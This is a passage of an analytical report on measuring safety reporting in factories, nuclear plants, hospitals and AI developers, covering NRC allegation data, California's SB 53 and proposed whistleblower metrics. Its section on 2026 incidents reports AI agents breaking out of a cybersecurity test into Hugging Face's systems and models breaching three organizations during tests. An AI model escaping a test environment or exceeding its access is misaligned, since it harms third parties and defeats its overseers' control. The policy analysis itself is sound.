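Even an accurate ratio would be an average over hazards that differ greatly in how often they kill. A factory might have 3,000 slips a year, of which 1 in 3,000 is fatal, and 10 episodes of excess pressure in a tank, of which 1 in 10 is fatal. Each hazard would cause one fatal accident a year on average. A campaign that cut slips to 1,500 would reduce near misses and minor incidents by about half, but fatal accidents by only a quarter, from 2 to 1.5. If the campaign also distracted engineers and the pressure episodes doubled, total incidents would still be down by about half, but fatal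 accidents would rise to 2.5.

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in March 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistakenly used its personal injury rate as an indicator of process safety, the control of dangerous substances and pressures. Better handrails and safety shoes reduce personal injuries but do not prevent explosions.

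Barnett and Wang (2000) found a similar mismatch among US airlines. Carriers with more nonfatal incidents did not have higher death rates, and if anything had slightly lower ones. This is weak evidence on its own, because fatal crashes are so rare that a single crash can determine a carrier's ranking, and because careful airlines may record more of their incidents.

Minor and severe events sometimes share causes. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of injuries, damage and near misses on British railways and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency. They argued that critics and supporters of Heinrich often confuse the claim that near misses and accidents have common causes with the claim that they occur in a constant ratio. Common causes are what make near misses worth studying, and they don't require a constant ratio. I would trust the claim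 of common causes only within one type of hazard, such as trains passing red signals.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tracks accident sequence precursors, which are equipment failures or disruptions that could have been a step toward reactor damage. Instead of treating them all alike, it uses a model of the plant to estimate how likely each was to lead to damage, and generally counts those with a chance of at least one in a million. A single event at one in a thousand carries a hundred times the combined risk of ten events at one in a million, even though it adds only one to the count.

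The number of precursors a year has fallen by about 60 percent since 2000, according to the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), and emergency shutdowns have roughly halved since the program's first five years. These figures don't depend on workers speaking up, so they are a useful check on reports. But the fall in precursors reflects an equal fall in risk only if their average severity stayed constant.

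### Allegations at nuclear plants

Anyone can bring a safety allegation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The agency received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Over five years, it substantiated about 22 percent of concerns about reactors and 47 percent of those about other users of radioactive material. The rates for 2024 were 18 and 39 percent, with some concerns still open.

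The substantiation rate can rise because workers have become afraid to report. Suppose workers raise 100 concerns and inspectors confirm 22. If fear then silences everyone except those with strong proof, workers might raise 30 concerns, of which inspectors confirm 12. The rate has risen from 22 to 40 percent, but the NRC learns of ten fewer real problems. Inspectors can also fail to confirm a true concern, as Feinstein's estimates of undetected plant violations imply.

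Complaints of retaliation are especially hard to interpret. By April 2025 the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 complaints, but most of those that warranted investigation were still open. Among the closed cases that had passed the initial legal test, 83 percent ended because the worker withdrew.

There is little evidence on timeliness. The plant totals in NRC's *Reactor Open Allegations by CY Received* add up to 81 allegations about operating reactors that remained open in June 2026. At the Clinton plant, the open cases came from three different years, and at least two must date from 2024 or earlier. But a count of open cases rises whenever more people come forward, so a fairer measure would be the share closed within, say, six months of arrival, with allegations about the most dangerous problems shown separately.

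The number of allegations also depends on how many people are working. People on site at the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia made 38 allegations in 2021 and 4 in 2024. Construction ended between those years, and thousands of builders left.

The NRC partly allows for this. It compares each plant with the median, which was three on-site allegations in 2024, and sets a higher threshold for plants with more staff. At a typical two-unit plant, more than nine allegations trigger a closer look at whether workers feel free to raise concerns. Two plants exceeded their thresholds in 2024, Saint Lucie in Florida with 20 allegations and Quad Cities in Illinois with 11.

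The closer look produced opposite results at Quad Cities and Saint Lucie. At Quad Cities, inspectors spoke to 179 people and judged the environment adequate. At Saint Lucie, they interviewed about 75 people in the operations department and concluded that senior managers' behavior had created a chilled work environment, the NRC's term for a place where people believe management discourages safety concerns. Most operators there would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. Twelve people from other departments said they felt free to speak, though most were hesitant to use the company's internal concerns program. The count was a good reason to investigate, but it was not a reliable guide to what inspectors would find.

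When the NRC decides that a chilled workplace needs correction, it typically sends the company a public letter. It sent none in 2024, and it did not cite Saint Lucie for a violation, because the company was already working on the problem, as the owner's spokeswoman pointed out in The Tributary. Inspectors returned in March 2025, spoke to 29 people and found no new problems.

Allegations about Saint Lucie from all outside sources then fell from 21 in 2024 to 3 in 2025, according to NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received*. Operators may have gone back to raising concerns with their managers, or they may have stopped raising them at all. The follow-up interviews favor the first explanation, but a larger round of confidential interviews like the one in 2024 would be better evidence.

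The threshold could miss the plants where workers are most afraid, just as a count of complaints could miss the worst supervisors in the garment factories. The main safeguard is to question workers at every plant, whatever its count. The NRC has done some of this during regular team inspections of how plants find and fix problems.

The NRC is scaling back that inspection. In March 2026 the Commission voted for changes that, together with others, cut routine inspection hours by 38 percent. The team will visit every three years instead of every two, with two inspectors instead of four, and will look only at plants' programs for correcting problems, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Industry representatives at an NRC meeting had also cited a proposal to end inspections of whether workers feel free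 to speak up. If the narrower scope means fewer interviews, the NRC will depend more on allegation counts at the plants where those counts are least informative.

### Activity, reporting quality and hazards removed

The measures used in these three industries fall into three groups, and each can change for reasons unrelated to safety.

| Measure | What it describes | What else could change it |
|---|---|---|
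| Reports, allegations or alerts in a year | Activity | Publicity, layoffs, the staff's threshold for sending an alert |
| Share of known harm that staff reported | Reporting quality | A narrower definition of harm |
| Substantiation rate | Reporting quality | Silence from people with weaker evidence |
| Confirmed allegations that led to regulatory action | Hazards removed, in part | A change in enforcement policy |
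| Hazards still corrected a year later | Hazards removed | How hard anyone looks for a recurrence |

The fourth measure exists for nuclear plants. The site figures in the NRC's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* add up to 129 allegations about operating reactors between January 2022 and June 2026. This is closer to a count of useful reports than the total received, but it counts a paperwork violation the same as a failed safety valve and leaves out problems that a company fixed before the NRC needed to act.

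Policy changes also affect this measure. The Commission has raised the threshold at which inspectors document a problem, so Morgan Lewis expects fewer findings of very low safety significance. A comparison of the years before and after would then show an improvement even if the plants had not changed. Under another change in 2026, moderate problems no longer count against a plant's oversight category if the plant identified them itself. This is similar to the bargain that pilots get and may encourage companies to look harder for problems, but it also makes the categories look better immediately.

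A hospital can measure more directly whether it has removed a hazard that occurs often. Suppose a pharmacist reports that two drugs come in nearly identical vials, and the hospital moves them to different shelves. Barcode scanners record each time someone picks the wrong vial, whether or not anyone reports it. If wrong picks fall from 12 to 3 per 10,000 doses and the hospital gives 200,000 doses a year, the change prevents 180 wrong picks a year. If 1 in 50 of those would have escaped the scanner's warning and harmed a patient, the change prevents about 3.6 injuries a year.

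The hospital would still have to ask whether someone else would soon have noticed the vials, and whether wrong picks were also declining on other shelves. It could estimate the 1 in 50 by reviewing the records of patients who received the wrong drug. For a hazard that has never caused an accident, the corresponding figure has to come from a model, and the estimate of harm prevented is only as reliable as that model.

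## AI developers: measures for safety reports about harm that has not happened

The worst harms that employees of AI developers might warn about have never happened, so evaluators can't count them the way a hospital can count wrong vials. The incidents that leading AI companies had disclosed by November 2026 had caused no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts. Evaluators therefore need other ways to measure whether these employees can raise a concern and whether anyone acts on it.

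### The rules in force and the figures they will produce

California enacted its law on advanced AI, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it covers few of them. The copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database of AI laws, shows how narrow the protection for whistleblowers is. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. They must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

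- the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the company has violated SB 53, for example by breaking the safety framework that it must publish.

Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter a monthly update and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report.

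From January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymized totals on the employee reports the office has reviewed. The state's Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents, which developers must report within 15 days of discovery. Both reports go to the legislature and the governor. SB 53 exempts the underlying documents from the state's public records law, so outsiders will have only the totals.

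The European Commission's AI Office launched a tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act on November 24, 2025 (Mondaq, *EU AI Office Launches Whistleblower Tool to Report AI Act Breaches*). It accepts reports from employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). A secure inbox lets them stay anonymous while they answer questions and follow the progress of their report. The EU's Whistleblower Directive was due to cover them from August 2, 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025), so they had no EU protection against retaliation for the first eight months. If reports rise after that date, the new protection is a more likely cause than a sudden rise in violations.

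The Commission also runs a complaints tool for the public, which requires names and contact details. Adding the two tools' totals would mix reports from insiders with reports from outsiders.

| Information | Who holds it | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee reports to California | Attorney General | Totals due from January 1, 2027 |
| Critical safety incidents in California | Office of Emergency Services | Totals due from January 1, 2027 |
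| Reports made inside a company | The company and its directors | SB 53 doesn't require it |
| Reports through the EU tool | AI Office | European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* page gives no number |
| Time a company takes to decide on a concern | The company | SB 53 doesn't require it |
| Employees who had a concern and kept quiet | Nobody | No |

No federal law specifically protects AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors but would not pay them. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual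 defense bill. Bills that have not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists AI whistleblower protections among the plans of Scott Wiener, an incoming member who wrote several of California's AI laws.

### What will move California's totals

The first totals will be small. Suppose the Attorney General reviews 12 reports in one year and 18 in the next, a 50% increase. If the underlying rate were steady at 15 a year, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more reports about three times in ten. The Attorney General must also leave out anything that would compromise a reporter's confidentiality. When few companies are covered and each has few people in the protected group, even a breakdown by company or subject could identify someone.

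Publicity will affect the early totals too. The California Attorney General's Office asked anyone with information about similar incidents to come forward when it announced a subpoena to OpenAI (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). New York's Attorney General had made a similar appeal to AI workers on September 17, according to Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). If California's total falls in 2027, the reason may be that the appeal is a year old by then.

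A company could reduce the number of reportable violations by promising less in its safety framework. Much of what worries employees is lawful. An engineer may think that two weeks of testing is too short for a new model, but no statute sets a minimum. If the company's own framework promises six weeks, though, cutting the testing to two violates SB 53, and the engineer can report that without proving a catastrophic risk. The company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so an evaluator should read those changes before treating a fall in reports as an improvement.

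Some incidents may also no longer be counted in California's total. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, even if that rule does not require the company to report anything to California. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has proposed a federal bill that would override some state laws on incident reporting. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a competing House bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting. Under either bill, California's figures might not be comparable from one year to the next.

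### A year without a disaster

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe at AI developers is 2 percent a year if employees have no working channel and 1 percent if they have one. A channel that halves the risk is a great success. But a quiet year is 98 percent likely without it and 99 percent likely with it. Someone who began with even odds that the channel works should raise them only to 50.3 percent after a quiet year:

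0.5 × 0.99 ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.503

After ten quiet years the figure is 52.5 percent. Reaching 95 percent would take about 290 quiet years, and the models would be very different long before then.

A catastrophe would also be weaker evidence against the channel than it would seem. A catastrophe is twice as likely without a working channel as with one, so the same person should lower their estimate that the channel works from 50 to 33 percent. After a real disaster, few people would lower it so little, and many would conclude that the channel had failed.

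The 2 and 1 percent figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. If the annual risk without a channel were 20 percent and the channel halved it, ten quiet years would be good evidence, raising the estimated probability that the channel works to about 76 percent. But few people would want to live with a risk that high for ten years to collect the evidence.

### Who noticed the 2026 incidents

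Smaller incidents are more informative because they have already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's coverage, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on July 16, four days before OpenAI found, on July 20, that its agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI published its technical report on August 26, 44 days after the attack ended.

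Anthropic took longer to disclose its own incidents. According to Anadolu Agency, the company disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, so at least three months passed between the earliest of those tests and the announcement.

California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened the part of the delay that came before discovery. The clock starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors its models badly can meet every deadline. An evaluator should split the delay in two:

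total delay = time from the incident to its discovery + time from discovery to the report

The deadline also applies only to critical safety incidents. A break-in by a model generally counts only if it causes catastrophic harm, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Probably not all of the 2026 break-ins would qualify.

The subpoena announcement mentions no earlier warning from an employee. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face attack as an example, but the employee who sees it coming is hypothetical. This is weak evidence that no employee foresaw the attack, because a warning to a manager would be in the company's private files and a warning to the Attorney General would be exempt from public records requests.

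In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegation is so far unproven. If it is true, someone inside the company knew, and the evidence in the case might show whether that person objected.

### Seven measures

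A safety concern prevents harm only if an employee notices the danger and is willing to report it, the company responds in time, and the response works. The seven measures below cover different stages of this process, because no single figure can describe all of it.

| Measure | Formula | Source | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reports | Useful, timely answers ÷ test reports sent | Outside auditor | Recognize the tests and answer them first |
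| Reporting rate | Staff who raised a concern ÷ staff who had one | Anonymous survey | Leave out contractors and people who have quit |
| Decisions in time | Concerns decided before the danger could arise ÷ concerns raised before then | Case files and launch records | Close difficult cases with no action |
| Earlier warnings | Incidents that someone had warned about ÷ incidents | Review after each incident | Discourage staff from writing warnings down |
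| Lasting fixes | Confirmed concerns still fixed a year later ÷ confirmed concerns | Repeat tests by outsiders | Confirm only what is easy to fix |
| Retaliation | Departure rate of reporters − rate of similar colleagues | Personnel records and surveys | Sideline reporters without dismissing them |
| Overlap | Employees' findings × evaluators' findings ÷ shared findings | Both lists of findings | Steer evaluators toward known problems |

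**Test reports.** Soltes found that one inquiry in ten to company hotlines got no timely response, and an auditor could repeat his method at AI developers. The questions should be harmless, since a false alarm about a dangerous model would take investigators away from real work. They should also have a right answer. For example, an employee could ask whether they must tell the company before going to the Attorney General. Under SB 53 the answer is no, so a company that answered yes would fail the test, however quickly it replied.

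Soltes was able to use public web forms, but an internal channel may be open only to staff, so the auditor would need volunteers inside the company. Results for any one company would be imprecise. If 2 of 20 test reports went unanswered, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 32 percent. Testing can therefore identify a broken channel but can't rank the working ones. It also reveals little about how managers treat a concern that would delay a launch.

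**Reporting rate.** A survey should ask employees whether they had a concern about serious harm, not whether they saw a violation, because much of the conduct that raises such concerns is lawful. Suppose 40 of a developer's 150 employees who work on serious risks had such a concern in the past year, and 22 of the 40 raised it with someone who could act. The reporting rate is then 55 percent.

Randomly changing some recorded answers, as Boudreau and colleagues did with garment workers, would protect these employees but make the estimate much less precise. If the system changed each "no" to "yes" with a 20 percent chance, the estimate of 18 silent employees could easily fall anywhere from 7 to 29. With a group this small, a trusted outside pollster who asks directly may work better.

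The survey must include former employees. If the 18 silent employees all resigned, the next survey of current staff would find that 22 out of 22 had spoken up. Confidentiality agreements make it harder to hear from former staff. Sayidali and colleagues describe how Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, which backed down after press coverage. An agreement like that would bias the results as well as reduce the number of responses, because senior staff tend to have the most equity to lose and may also know the most.

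SB 53 now forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. An auditor could check compliance by reading a random sample of exit agreements, which would be more reliable than asking people what they remember signing.

AI developers should report the share of safety concerns they decide before a model's release, separately for serious and minor concerns. A median response time can hide late decisions on the serious ones. Suppose employees raise ten concerns before a release. The company settles eight minor ones in 5 days each but takes 60 days over two serious ones, by which time the model is on sale. The median is 5 days and 80 percent of the concerns were decided in time, but neither serious one was.

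For each concern, someone other than the project's manager should record the earliest date on which the danger could arise, whether that is the start of a test, use inside the company or public release. The release date is public, but it can be too late to serve as the deadline for a warning. The model that reached Hugging Face was still in testing, so a warning about that test would have been useful only before the test began, months before any customer could have bought the model.

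A company could improve its score by closing cases quickly without acting on them, or by asking employees to resubmit concerns so that the clock restarts. SB 53 makes restarting the clock harder for large developers because they must update the reporter monthly on the investigation and any action taken. An employee who keeps these messages has a dated record that the company can't change.

After each incident, reviewers search the company's files and interview staff in confidence to find out whether anyone had warned of it. The results are easy to misread because these reviews miss any warning that prevented an incident.

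Suppose a developer has 30 hazards, employees warn about 20 of them, and every hazard that the company leaves alone leads to an incident.

| Warnings acted on | Incidents | Incidents with an earlier warning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of 20 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 15 of 20 | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| 19 of 20 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The share falls as managers get better at listening, even though employees are equally alert in all three rows. It would also fall if employees stopped speaking up, so a low share could be good or bad, and the reporting rate from the survey helps to tell which. A high share is a clear sign that managers ignore warnings.

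Hindsight can also make a vague complaint about rushed testing seem like an accurate prediction after something goes wrong. To guard against this, reviewers could mix warnings about real incidents with warnings about things that never happened, then ask someone who doesn't know which are which to judge whether each warning was specific enough to act on.

Companies have an incentive not to keep the evidence. If managers encourage staff to raise worries by phone, or send them all through lawyers who can claim confidentiality, the reviewers will find fewer warnings. The interviews are the main protection against this.

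An investigator can confirm a report of unlawful conduct by establishing that someone broke a rule, but when the reported danger is lawful, the investigator can often confirm only the facts. If an employee reports that a team skipped a safety test, for example, the investigator can confirm that it did, but whether skipping it was dangerous may remain a matter of opinion. Counting a concern as confirmed when its facts are right would keep a company from rejecting accurate reports merely because it disagrees about the risk.

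The company may then decide to accept the risk. That can be legitimate, but it should not count as a fix. A developer that fixed 9 of 10 confirmed concerns may not have fixed the worst one, so directors should receive a list of the unfixed concerns and the age of each, along with the percentage fixed. SB 53 already requires large developers to share reports and responses with their directors every quarter.

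A year later, an outside evaluator should repeat the test that exposed the problem, preferably on the company's newest model, because a fix to an old model may not carry over.

**Retaliation.** Suppose 20 employees report concerns under their own names and 5 of them, or 25 percent, leave within a year, compared with 12 percent of similar colleagues. Chance alone would produce 5 or more departures about 8 percent of the time, so the difference would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove retaliation. Evaluators could pool data from several companies and years to reduce the role of chance.

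It is difficult to judge whether a particular dismissal was retaliation. In an editorial, Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a risky product launch. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised and cited misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees can almost never prove retaliation in such a case. SB 53 makes this somewhat easier for the employees it covers. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

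Counting departures also misses less visible punishments, such as moving a reporter to an unimportant project, which a survey might pick up. A company cannot calculate these measures for anonymous reporters without identifying them, and it should not try.

### Overlap between employees and outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who test a developer's models can supply a second, separate list of problems. The capture-recapture formula from the cartel example then gives an estimate of how many problems exist. Suppose employees report 10 distinct problems, evaluators find 9, and 3 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30:

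10 × 9 ÷ 3 = 30

The two lists together contain 16 different problems (10 + 9 − 3), so about 14 remain undiscovered. If 5 problems had been on both lists instead, the estimate would be 18:

10 × 9 ÷ 5 = 18

With two more matches, there would be 14 known problems, and the estimate of undiscovered ones would fall from 14 to about 4.

Two matches can easily occur by chance. If there are 30 problems and the two groups search independently, they will share 5 or more about 10 percent of the time. They will share only 1 about 9 percent of the time, and the formula would then give 90. With no matches, the formula would divide by zero. An evaluator with lists this short should publish the range, or just the lists and their overlap.

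The independence assumption is doubtful here, as it was in estimates of hidden cartels. Employees may mostly report problems inside the company, such as weak monitoring of a model during training, while evaluators see only the finished model. The overlap would then be small and the estimate too high. It's best to apply the formula only to problems that both groups had a real chance of finding.

A developer could also improve the result without fixing anything. If it steers evaluators toward two problems that employees have already reported, and the evaluators find those instead of two new ones, the overlap rises from 3 to 5 and the estimate drops from 30 to 18. The evaluators should therefore finish their work before seeing the employees' reports, and they, not the company, should decide which findings match.

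Regular outside reviews would make this measure much more practical. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce to review each covered developer regularly. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarize how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't have to use any particular evaluator or publish a list of problems that could serve as the second source.

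### Whether to measure outcomes at all

A strict approach would measure only the quality of the reporting channel: whether employees know about it, whether they get a response, whether it protects them, and whether the law covers the people most likely to see a danger. Measures of what happens after a report are all noisy at this scale, and publishing them gives companies a reason to suppress bad news. A company may confirm fewer concerns if it knows regulators will compare its unfixed ones with a rival's. Companies can also control the quality of a channel, and auditors can check it this year.

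Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to California's SB 53 narrowed the group of people it protects. An engineer outside the safety teams who discovers a serious flaw might not be covered by its special protections, though the general California law protecting employees who report violations would still apply. Sayidali and colleagues object to the law's threshold of catastrophic harm and prefer the standard in Grassley's bill, which would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. A lower threshold would also produce more reports to learn from, but if a federal system used the broader standard, its totals could not be compared with California's.

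Measuring only the quality of a reporting channel doesn't show whether the company acts on the reports. A company could score well on every measure by answering each report within a day, thanking the employee and retaliating against nobody, then release the model on schedule without addressing any of the concerns. Employees would eventually notice and stop reporting, but the surveys might take years to show this.

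*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer, and others, 2026), describes the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. By that standard, measuring the quality of reporting channels is not enough, because it doesn't show what employees were worried about. The report also recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

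As a reasonable compromise, regulators could publish each company's channel test results, which identify no reporter and are hard to improve except by improving the channel. They could collect the time to a decision, the fixes and the earlier warnings in confidence, and publish only totals for all developers over several years. A company would then gain little publicly from hiding an unfixed concern, though it might still want to hide it from the regulator.

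California could start publishing such measures without a new law, because SB 53 already requires the Attorney General's yearly report to include anonymized and aggregated information about employees' reports and doesn't specify which information. Besides a total, the first yearly report could give the share of employee reports that concerned a danger rather than a violation, the share that employees had already raised inside the company, and the typical wait for a decision. The share already raised internally would be particularly useful as the first public sign of how often employees of AI developers go to the state after their company has failed to satisfy them.
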